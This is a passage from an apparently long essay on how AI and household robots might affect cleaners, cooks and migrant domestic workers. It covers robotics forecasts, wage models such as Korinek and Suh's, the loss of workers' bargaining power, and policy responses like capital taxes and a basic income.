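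Workers in physical jobs have fared better. In *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*, Levanon (2026) lists both office jobs lost to AI and a shortage of blue-collar labour among the main features of the American labour market. Lower immigration contributes to the shortage. Cooks and cleaners could still lose work to automation, since a shortage also gives employers a reason to buy machines.

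### Forecasts for physical work

The most prominent forecasts of advanced AI leave out housework. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms about nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, provided such AI arrives this century. A system could meet that standard without being able to do physical chores such as emptying a dishwasher.

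*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) included household robots in three scenarios for 2030, which it presented to economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. With slow progress, robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. With moderate progress, they wash dishes as fast as people, and with rapid progress they can help in any home or factory in the world. Robots count as able to do a task only if they can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

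Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance on average. Each scenario covers research, writing and programming as well as household tasks, and respondents chose whichever fitted best overall, so the figure is not a forecast about housework. No scenario combined highly capable software with clumsy robots. Even the slow scenario requires considerable progress in robotics, because no robot on sale in December 2026 can unload a dishwasher as cheaply and reliably as a person.

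If progress is rapid, the economists expect the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They expect AI to cause about half of the fall, equivalent to around 10 million jobs. They did not estimate how many of these would be in cleaning or kitchens.

On the forecasting website Metaculus, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. Such a robot could still do those tasks badly. Mantic's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* gives a 49% chance of a household robot that does chores reliably by the same date.

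Even under an optimistic sales forecast, most domestic workers would keep their jobs. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) estimates that 3.47 million humanoids will be sold for domestic tasks before 2031, though this is based on only 23 forecasters. If all those robots were still running, and each worked 1,000 hours a year at half a person's speed, they would do the work of about 870,000 full-time workers. That is 1.1% of the world's domestic workers, and many of the robots would replace their owners' housework rather than a paid worker's.

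Bank of America expects 3 billion humanoid robots by 2060 (Fortune, 2026). The bank acknowledges technical, regulatory and economic obstacles, and nobody can usefully predict the sales of a product that hardly exists over the next 34 years. How soon robots could replace people depends on how fast factories can build them as well as on how skilled they are. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies can copy software but have to build each robot.

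Progress in software could still shorten the wait for robots that can do domestic work. Engineers already use AI to write code for robots and train robots in simulation, so an AI that did most of a roboticist's job might soon make robots good enough to do a cleaner's job. Kitchen work could then be automated years, rather than decades, after office work.

### Would office workers take cleaning jobs?

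Until that happens, cleaners may have more to fear from unemployed office workers than from robots. Cleaning and kitchen work require few qualifications, so people who lose other jobs can move into them. If enough did, pay would fall. A rough formula for the fall is

(ΔL/L)/ε

where ΔL/L is the percentage increase in workers and ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1%.

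Suppose ε is 1 and a tenth of the people whose office-support jobs are officially projected to disappear by 2035 turn to cleaning or basic kitchen work. These occupations have 8.3 million jobs, so the extra 75,000 people would lower pay by about 0.9%. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, estimate that 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need new ones over the next decade. If a tenth of them turned to cleaning or basic kitchen work, pay there would fall by about 13%. Minimum wages would prevent part of the fall, but some people would then find no work.

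The figure of a tenth is only an assumption. Ramírez and colleagues find that about 85% of growing jobs require a certificate or other credential, and that only one displaced worker in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining. Both findings make people more likely to settle for jobs without such requirements. But a former accounts clerk may prefer to wait, retire early or take another office job at lower pay.

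So far there is little sign that displaced office workers are crowding into service jobs. Low-paid workers' wages have kept up with prices, and young graduates are struggling most to find work. No study has yet measured how many displaced office workers are moving into service jobs or how this affects pay.

Crowding would also delay the arrival of robots. If a maid's pay fell by 13%, the break-even price of an operator-free robot in a home with ten hours of housework a week would drop from about $22,200 to $19,300, so a $20,000 robot would no longer be worth buying. Households that still had good incomes would hire more help, much as they did when automation in firms widened the wage gap after 1960. But many people who employ cleaners are office workers, and those who lost their jobs would stop employing them.

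Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, wants the government to prevent such crowding by creating jobs in care, education and public services. Irwin and Brown quote his reason: "Tighter job markets give workers options."

### Migrant workers and the money they send home

About 12 million of the world's domestic workers are migrants, and many of them lose the right to stay in the country when they lose their job. In Hong Kong, a foreign domestic worker generally has two weeks to leave once her contract ends. In Singapore, her work permit is tied to her employer. She can't stay and wait for another kind of job, as a local cleaner can, so her unemployment appears in her home country's statistics, if it appears at all.

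Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that automation could reduce opportunities for migrants from poorer countries, but that it has more potential in housework than in care. Many migrants do both. A family whose maid also looks after a grandmother would still need someone in the flat if a robot did the cleaning. In Japan, nursing homes with robots were more likely than others to have hired immigrants, but Eggleston and colleagues found no evidence that the robots increased or reduced such hiring.

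Low pay gives many migrants some protection from robots. For many years, the Philippines required foreign employers to pay its domestic workers at least $400 a month. For a maid who works 250 hours a month, that is $1.60 an hour, about half of what the cook in Bengaluru earns. Robots will probably threaten migrants first in places such as the United States, where an hour of cleaning costs ten times as much. In Hong Kong, the minimum wage for foreign domestic workers was about $650 a month in late 2025, not counting food and lodging. NEO's rent of $499 a month is already lower, so the main protection for these jobs is that the robot can't yet do them.

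Nobody records migrant domestic workers' remittances separately. If each of the 12 million sent home $200 a month, the total would be almost $29 billion a year, or about 4% of the $685 billion that the World Bank estimated poorer countries received in remittances in 2024. Losing a tenth of the jobs would cost the workers' families about $2.9 billion a year. Countries such as the Philippines, where remittances of all kinds equal about 8% of national output, would bear a disproportionate share of that loss.

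Research on other shocks shows what the families would lose. The 1997 Asian financial crisis changed the value of Filipino migrants' earnings by amounts that depended on where they worked. Dean Yang found in 2008 that when a migrant's foreign currency gained 10% against the peso, the family received about 6% more in remittances. Children in these families stayed in school longer and did less paid work. Michael Clemens and Erwin Tiongson later compared the families of Filipinos who narrowly passed a language test for jobs in South Korea with the families of those who narrowly failed. Families with someone abroad spent far more, including on education and health, but did not save more.

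Families who spend the money as it arrives have little to fall back on if it stops. Many also borrow to pay recruitment fees, so a maid whose employer replaced her in her first year could go home with more debt than when she left. The losses would probably begin with employers not hiring a new maid when the old one's contract ended. The women who would have taken those jobs would never leave home, so no count of dismissed workers would include them.

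## Whether the rich would still need poor workers

A maid whose employer replaces her with a robot loses her wages. Several writers fear that the poor would lose more than wages if machines took over most work, because rich people and governments would no longer need them and would have less reason to treat them well. These writers think the need for poor people's labour protects them, whereas Mandeville thought it was a reason for the rich to keep people poor.

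### The argument about lost bargaining power

The argument has four steps:

1. Rich people need poor people's labour, and this gives the poor some power.
2. Robots will be able to supply that labour.
3. Rich people will own the robots.
4. The poor will therefore lose their bargaining power, and with it much of their income and political influence.

In *Four Futures* (2016), the American writer Peter Frase assumed that machines could do all productive work, a premise he called "deliberately hyperbolic", according to Peace News' *Peter Frase, Four Futures*. He imagined four societies that differ in whether resources are plentiful and whether people share them equally. In "rentism", there is plenty for everyone, but a few people own the patents and designs and charge everyone else for using them. In "exterminism", resources are scarce and a rich minority controls them. The New Statesman quotes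 his warning that automation could make most people "superfluous from the standpoint of the ruling elite". According to a review by Szetela, Frase expected the real future to combine all four societies.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares advanced AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has little financial reason to build schools, because it doesn't need its citizens to earn taxable wages. Drago and Laine argue that AI could put every government and large company in this position, and that most people would lose their main source of power, their ability to do useful work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They distinguish a future in which people live comfortably but lose influence from one in which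 people can't afford basic necessities.

Both works are mainly about AI that replaces mental work, and Drago and Laine expect capable robots to come later. If they are right, cleaners and cooks would keep their bargaining power longer than analysts.

### Whether being necessary gives workers power

An employer's need for workers helps them only if they can stop working and still support themselves. The slave owners Aristotle described needed their slaves for almost everything, but the slaves had little power because they couldn't refuse to work. Migrants do most of the private-sector work in Kuwait and Qatar, yet they have no vote and few legal ways to strike.

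Household workers have sometimes managed this. In the summer of 1881, Black washerwomen in Atlanta formed a society to demand higher pay, and within weeks about 3,000 people had joined their strike. Businessmen responded with a plan for a steam laundry that would pay no tax. Employers can therefore weaken workers by credibly threatening to use a machine, even before it replaces anyone.

Economists often describe a bargain between two people with a formula like this one:

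w = b + β(c − b)

A cleaner's wage depends on what she could earn elsewhere, what the household's best alternative would cost, and the share of the difference she gets. Suppose she could earn $12 an hour elsewhere, the household values its own time at $30 an hour, and they split the difference evenly. Her wage is then $21. A robot with its own operator costs about $55 for an hour's worth of work, so it doesn't change her wage, because the household would rather do the cleaning itself. A robot without an operator costs about $15 and would cut her wage to $13.50. If the robot's cost fell below $12, no wage would suit both sides and she would lose the job.

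Machines can also weaken workers by making their skills less important. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) describes how specialised workers lose bargaining power when machinery makes employers less dependent on them. This may happen to wok chefs when restaurants buy automatic woks.

The assumption that the rich will own the robots also needs qualifying. IZA World of Labor argues that the effect of robots on workers and inequality depends on who owns them. A household robot is a consumer product like a washing machine, and owning one gives a family free time but no power over anyone else. Owning the companies that make them is different, and the richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households own. But competition can pass most of the benefit to buyers, as it did when iRobot's shareholders did badly while robot vacuums became better and cheaper.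 For rentism to develop, patents, exclusive software or subscriptions would have to keep competitors out.

### When automation raises wages and when it destroys them

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a simple model to work out how wages change as machines take over more tasks. The economy needs every task, and doing more of one can only partly make up for doing less of another. A restaurant with no clean plates can't solve the problem by cooking more food. People can do all the tasks, while machines can do only a share of them, Φ (phi). Output is

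Y = A[K^((σ−1)/σ)·Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ)·(1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is the amount of capital, including robots, L is the amount of labour and A is productivity. The parameter σ (sigma), which is below 1, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. The wage is

w = A^((σ−1)/σ)·(Y/L)^(1/σ)·(1−Φ)^(1/σ)

These formulas hold while Φ is below K/(K + L). Above that point, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people do the same tasks as machines. A unit of labour and a unit of capital then both earn A.

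The table works through an example in which A and L are 1 and σ is 0.5.

| Tasks machines can do | Output, 4 units of capital | Wage, 4 units of capital | Labour's share of output, 4 units of capital | Wage, 9 units of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.54 | 1.51 | 98% | 1.54 |
| 40% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 90% | 2.52 |
| 60% | 4.00 | 2.56 | 64% | 4.00 |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% | 3.24 |
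| 100% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% | 1.00 |

Wages rise at first because machines do part of the work cheaply, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which eventually pushes wages down. With four units of capital, wages collapse by the time machines can do 80% of tasks. With nine units, wages at that point are still more than three times their starting level, because there is enough capital to keep labour scarce. When machines can do everything, extra capital doesn't keep wages up.

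Wages therefore depend on whether some necessary tasks always require people, and on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation. Under Korinek and Suh's illustrative values, faster automation speeds up long-run wage growth as long as it removes less than 9% of the remaining human tasks a year. Between 9% and 18%, it slows wage growth, and above 18%, wages fall to their floor. These percentages depend on the chosen values and are not forecasts.

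In a simulation where machines took over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grew by about 2% a year. When machines took over all tasks within 20 years, wages rose slightly and then collapsed before automation was complete. When full automation took five years, they collapsed after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation caused wages to collapse, but machines still could not do some tasks, and wages began to recover around the ninth year as capital caught up with automation.

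Scarce land or minerals make the outlook worse for workers. If a resource in fixed supply accounts for a tenth of output, wages in the model peak after about ten years, and labour loses its scarcity value after 25, even though some tasks always need people. Automated research could instead raise A, and with it the wage floor. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) similarly finds that labour income depends on the productivity of the rest of the economy as well as on the shrinking share of tasks done by people.

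In the basic model, a single representative household owns all the capital and does all the work, so there are no rich or poor people. Because it owns the capital, this household is better off after its wages collapse than before automation began. In the table, its income is five times what it was at the start. A family that owned no capital would receive only the wage of 1, less than half what it earned at the peak. The model shows when wages collapse but not who becomes poor, because that depends on who owns the capital.

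Cleaners might not become well paid even if housework were among the last tasks that only people could do. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, every worker can do every task, so people who lost office jobs would compete for cleaning work. They also consider workers who differ in the most complex task they can do, and find that incomes could then rise without limit for a shrinking group at the top. That version probably understates cleaners' prospects, because making a bed is easy for most people but hard for a machine.

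### What a falling labour share does to pay

Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of American output as stable at around 60% for more than a century. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report that it fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. *A Robot Economy* (2026), an investment commentary from Advisor Perspectives, reports that the share recently reached its lowest in more than 75 years of official data. These figures come from different data series, but the share has declined in recent decades.

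A smaller labour share needn't mean lower pay. Average hourly pay is labour's share multiplied by output per hour, so a fall in the share from 67.8% to 58.4% leaves average pay unchanged if output per hour rises by 16%. American output per hour rose by much more than that over those 32 years.

Autor and Kausik argue that the fall in labour's share of income helped to raise wages. They estimate that a 1% fall in the share directly cuts wages by 1%, but that the accompanying automation raises them by about 3.4%, for a net gain of 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth from 1954 to 2019 to the decline. They also found that a lower labour share would raise average wages in all eleven other industrialised countries they studied.

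The size of this effect is doubtful because it depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, and therefore on the unit of measurement. If there is $200 of capital for each hour worked, the logarithm is 5.3 with capital in dollars but −1.6 with capital in thousands of dollars. Switching to thousands can turn the estimated gain into a loss with no change in the economy. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets, and say that wages would fall if companies had reduced labour's share by using market power. Their result concerns average wages, so some workers could still lose.

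Other economists focus on who receives the rest of the income. In *Uneven Growth*, Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation raises the return on wealth, which benefits people who already have some, while incomes at the bottom may stagnate. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect inequality to keep growing if machines can do all work. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects that such scenarios involve several separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers and how quickly equipment wears out. Durability matters a lot for household robots, which may last only about three years.

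### The people who build and repair robots

A robot that needed no operator would still need people to make and maintain it. If the whole price of a $20,000 robot went to wages at $40 an hour, it would pay for 500 hours of this work. That is an upper estimate, because part of the price is profit. A robot that works 1,000 hours a year at half a person's speed does 1,500 hours' worth of housework in three years, so each hour spent making or maintaining it would replace at least three hours in the home. At $8 an hour, however, the same price could pay for 2,500 hours, more than the robot saves. The true number would again be lower, but a robot built by poorly paid workers could still involve a lot of hidden labour.

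In *Who Produces the Robots?* (2021), Gersbach and Schmassmann argue that this new dependence will mostly be on skilled workers. Factories that made earlier machines employed many people with few qualifications, so progress in making machines tended to raise low wages. Designing, building and repairing robots requires more skill, so in their model, progress in making robots can raise skilled workers' pay and lower unskilled workers' pay. This happens if robots replace unskilled labour more easily than consumers switch between what the two groups produce. The model treats all robot-making as skilled work, although making real robots also requires miners, assemblers and people who film chores for training data.

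*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a study of delivery robots, reviews research on the people who monitor machines, correct their data and repair their breakdowns. Much of this work is hidden from customers, as is the work of people who operate home robots remotely. A rich household with a robot would still need other people's labour, but it might depend on a well-paid technician instead of a poor cleaner. It could do without workers only if robots also built, repaired and supplied other robots.

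### Whether equal pay would end domestic service

Equal pay would end much domestic service even without robots. Krenz and Strulik's model implies that if a cleaner earns as much as her employer and works no faster, the employer must work as long to pay her as it would take to do the cleaning, and longer once earnings are taxed. If the employer keeps 70 cents of each dollar earned and pays the cleaner's full wage out of that, the cleaner has to work at least 1.43 times as fast as the employer to be worth hiring.

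Full-time service would decline most, because a household that lives on one wage can't pay the same wage to somebody else. People would still pay for help with jobs that professionals do much faster, such as cleaning high windows, and for help when illness or old age kept them from doing the work themselves.

Sweden, where wages are unusually equal, offers a partial test of whether households hire help without a large wage gap. Few Swedish households formally employed cleaners before 2007, when the government began to cover half the labour cost of household services through the tax system. Hundreds of thousands of people a year came to use the scheme. As in Belgium, taxpayers made up for a wage gap too small to support much hiring on its own. Part of the increase was probably informal work that became legal.

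A society can also share menial work. Members of Israeli kibbutzim, communities that originally held nearly all property in common, took turns in the kitchen and dining hall. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people should share at least some of the dirty work, partly so that doing it would no longer mark people as a lower class. But many kibbutzim later hired outsiders, so sharing can be hard to sustain once cheaper workers are available.

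Someone who lived on investments could still hire servants if everyone earned equal wages. A person with $10 million a year from shares could pay a cook a lawyer's salary. The employer must be much richer than the cook, but the cook needn't be poor. The claim that the rich need cheap labour therefore applies more to salaried professionals than to the very rich. If robots greatly increased the income of the very rich, they could afford more human servants as well as more robots.

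### The demand for human service

Some customers value the person as well as the work. In the 1980s the sociologist Judith Rollins worked as a maid for ten employers around Boston. She argued in *Between Women* (1985) that employers wanted deference as well as clean houses, because deference confirmed their sense of superiority. Peter Bearman's *Doormen* (2005) describes New York apartment buildings that employ people to open doors and greet residents, although automatic doors have existed for decades. The doormen spend much of their time waiting, but they also take deliveries and watch for intruders.

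In experiments published in 2021, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found that people preferred human to robotic labour more strongly for things with symbolic value, such as those that express the buyer's personality. A mopped bathroom floor usually lacks the symbolic value of a handmade wedding cake.

People sometimes pay to avoid human service. In 2025 the price-comparison company Obi found that rides in Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco cost about $5 more on average than Uber rides. Passengers may have paid extra for privacy, a newer car or the novelty, but enough of them gave up having a driver to cast doubt on the idea that wealthier customers generally want a person to serve them. Many households would probably choose a machine over a human cleaner too, especially those uncomfortable with a stranger seeing their mess.

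Korinek and Suh call work that society reserves for people even though machines could do it, such as being a priest or a judge, "nostalgic jobs". Enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce and wages rising. Drago and Laine object that demand for human workers doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for them. Parents may want human teachers, for instance, but governments might no longer have a reason to fund schools. This objection applies less to servants of the rich, because their employers would have plenty of money.

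Employers who want deference from human servants could preserve domestic service as an occupation without protecting most low-paid workers. If the richest 1% of American households each kept two servants for pleasure or status, they would employ about 2.7 million people, equal to about a third of the 8.3 million jobs in cleaning and basic kitchen work.

### André Gorz on the new servants

The French philosopher André Gorz argued that automation could create a servant class. In *Critique of Economic Reason*, first published in French in 1988, he observed that industry needed fewer and fewer hours of work. Some people kept well-paid, demanding jobs, while others lost secure work and had to sell personal services to the first group. Gorz argued that society could have shared the benefit by shortening everyone's working week.

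Gorz objected that much of this service saves no labour overall. If an executive pays someone to do two hours of cleaning, the executive gains two free hours and the cleaner spends two hours working. A washing machine reduces the total time people spend on laundry. Gorz gave the example of shoe-shining, which customers could do themselves in less time than they spend sitting for it, and argued that they pay for the pleasure of being served.

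Economists can reply that some hours are more valuable than others. If a surgeon uses the two hours to operate on a patient, society gains something the cleaner could not have provided. The reply is weaker if the surgeon spends them at the gym. The cleaner may also prefer the job to her alternatives, though Gorz's complaint was partly that her alternatives were so poor. In *Is It Wrong to Pay for Housework?* (2002), Gabrielle Meagher examined such objections and argued that paying for housework isn't wrong in itself, provided the worker has decent conditions.

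Gorz's objection about time wouldn't apply to robots, since an hour of robot cleaning frees one person without occupying another. But robots wouldn't remove what he saw as the cause of the servant class. If automation left many people without other work, some would offer to serve the rich for very low pay, and rich people who enjoyed being served might hire them alongside their robots. The number of servants could then rise even though the rich had less practical need for them. Wealth that doesn't come from citizens' labour can coexist with widespread domestic service, as in Gulf countries, where oil revenue let many families hire maids from poorer countries.

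### Workers' dependence on employers

Poor workers usually need their employers more urgently than their employers need them. Adam Smith noted in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a master may need workers as much as they need him in the long run, but that "the necessity is not so immediate". A cleaner who loses her clients may be unable to pay her rent, which is a more urgent problem than a rich family's dusty floors. In recent Federal Reserve surveys, more than a third of American adults said they couldn't cover an unexpected $400 expense entirely with cash or its equivalent.

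A cleaner with eight equal clients loses an eighth of her income if one of them buys a robot, but a live-in maid whose employer replaces her with one loses all her income and her home, even if the robot can do only most of her work. She risks even more if her right to stay in the country depends on her employer.

Changing such rules can improve workers' position without any change in technology. In 2011 the United Arab Emirates made it easier for migrants to change employers when their contracts ended. Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang found in 2016 that the reform raised the earnings of migrants already there and made them less likely to leave the country. It also reduced demand for new migrants and lowered their pay. The study covered employees of firms, not maids in private homes, who often face stricter rules.

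Some political philosophers call this kind of subjection to another person's unchecked power "domination". Cordelli (2026) doubts that domination best explains what is distinctively wrong with labour relations under capitalism, and thinks the usual criticism also neglects control over investment. Whoever controls investment can choose between robots that help cleaners and robots that replace them.

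### Ownership, cheap robots, taxes and rights

People who owned enough capital would not need to sell their labour. Norway's public oil fund is worth more than $300,000 for each citizen, according to Drago and Laine. If the government paid out 3% of it a year, each person would receive about $9,000. That would make it easier to refuse a bad job, but it is far less than a Norwegian wage. Countries without such a fund would need many years of saving or large transfers of existing wealth.

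*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputes that people could simply live off their shares in an economy run by AI. Owners depend on laws that protect their property, and those laws depend on political power. Pensioners already live on savings and investments without working, but they live in states where people still make and enforce the laws.

Giving everyone a cheap household robot would share free time more equally and spare poor parents the choice between housework and sleep. But it would not replace a cleaner's wages. If every family had a robot, she couldn't earn a living by renting hers out, because competition would push the rent down to its running cost.

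Taxes and transfers could replace wages lost to automation. Paying all 2.3 million American domestic workers what they typically earn would cost about $48 billion a year, less than 0.2% of national output, which a rich country could easily afford. Replacing everybody's wages would cost more than half of national output, so full automation would require a new way of distributing most of the country's income.

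Even that might be affordable. In the example with four units of capital, a worker earns 1 and the owners of capital earn 4 under full automation. A 39% tax on capital income would raise the worker's income back to 2.56, the wage when machines could do 60% of tasks. This assumes that the tax doesn't reduce investment or drive capital abroad. Albrecht reports that Trammell and Patel think that, under full automation, a worldwide progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Drago and Laine doubt that countries would cooperate, because a state that taxed its AI companies to pay a basic income could fall behind its competitors.

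Governments could also slow automation. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that limits automation to maximise wage growth. Wages keep rising, but the country eventually gives up almost all its potential output. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favour a tax-funded basic income. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) summarises a proposal by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams to combine a basic income with a shorter working week and democratic control of technology, which is close to what Gorz wanted.

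A basic income would also strengthen the bargaining position of people who still worked. In the earlier example, a robot that costs $15 reduces the cleaner's wage to $13.50. If a basic income made her unwilling to work for less than $14, her wage would rise to $14.50. If it made her unwilling to work for less than $16, the household would buy the robot, but she could afford to lose the job.

These remedies require governments to keep serving people whose labour they don't need. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, urges governments to act before they lose the incentive to do so. The history of oil states suggests that the incentive matters but doesn't determine the outcome. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource revenue per person and long-lasting autocratic rulers. Between 1971 and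 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend on welfare when they see a threat to their power.

Being a democracy before the windfall also seems to help. Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would be more dangerous than oil, because an oil state still needs people for its police and army, and those people can refuse orders.

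Formal rights may not be enough if the rich can turn wealth into political influence. *Property and Political Power* (Claassen, 2021) discusses Jeffrey Winters's argument that democracies have failed to separate the two and that many are oligarchies in practice. But political influence needn't depend on current work. Retired people do little paid work and receive large public transfers, and politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions because retirees vote. Many migrant domestic workers, by contrast, cannot vote where they live, even though the families they work for need them every day.
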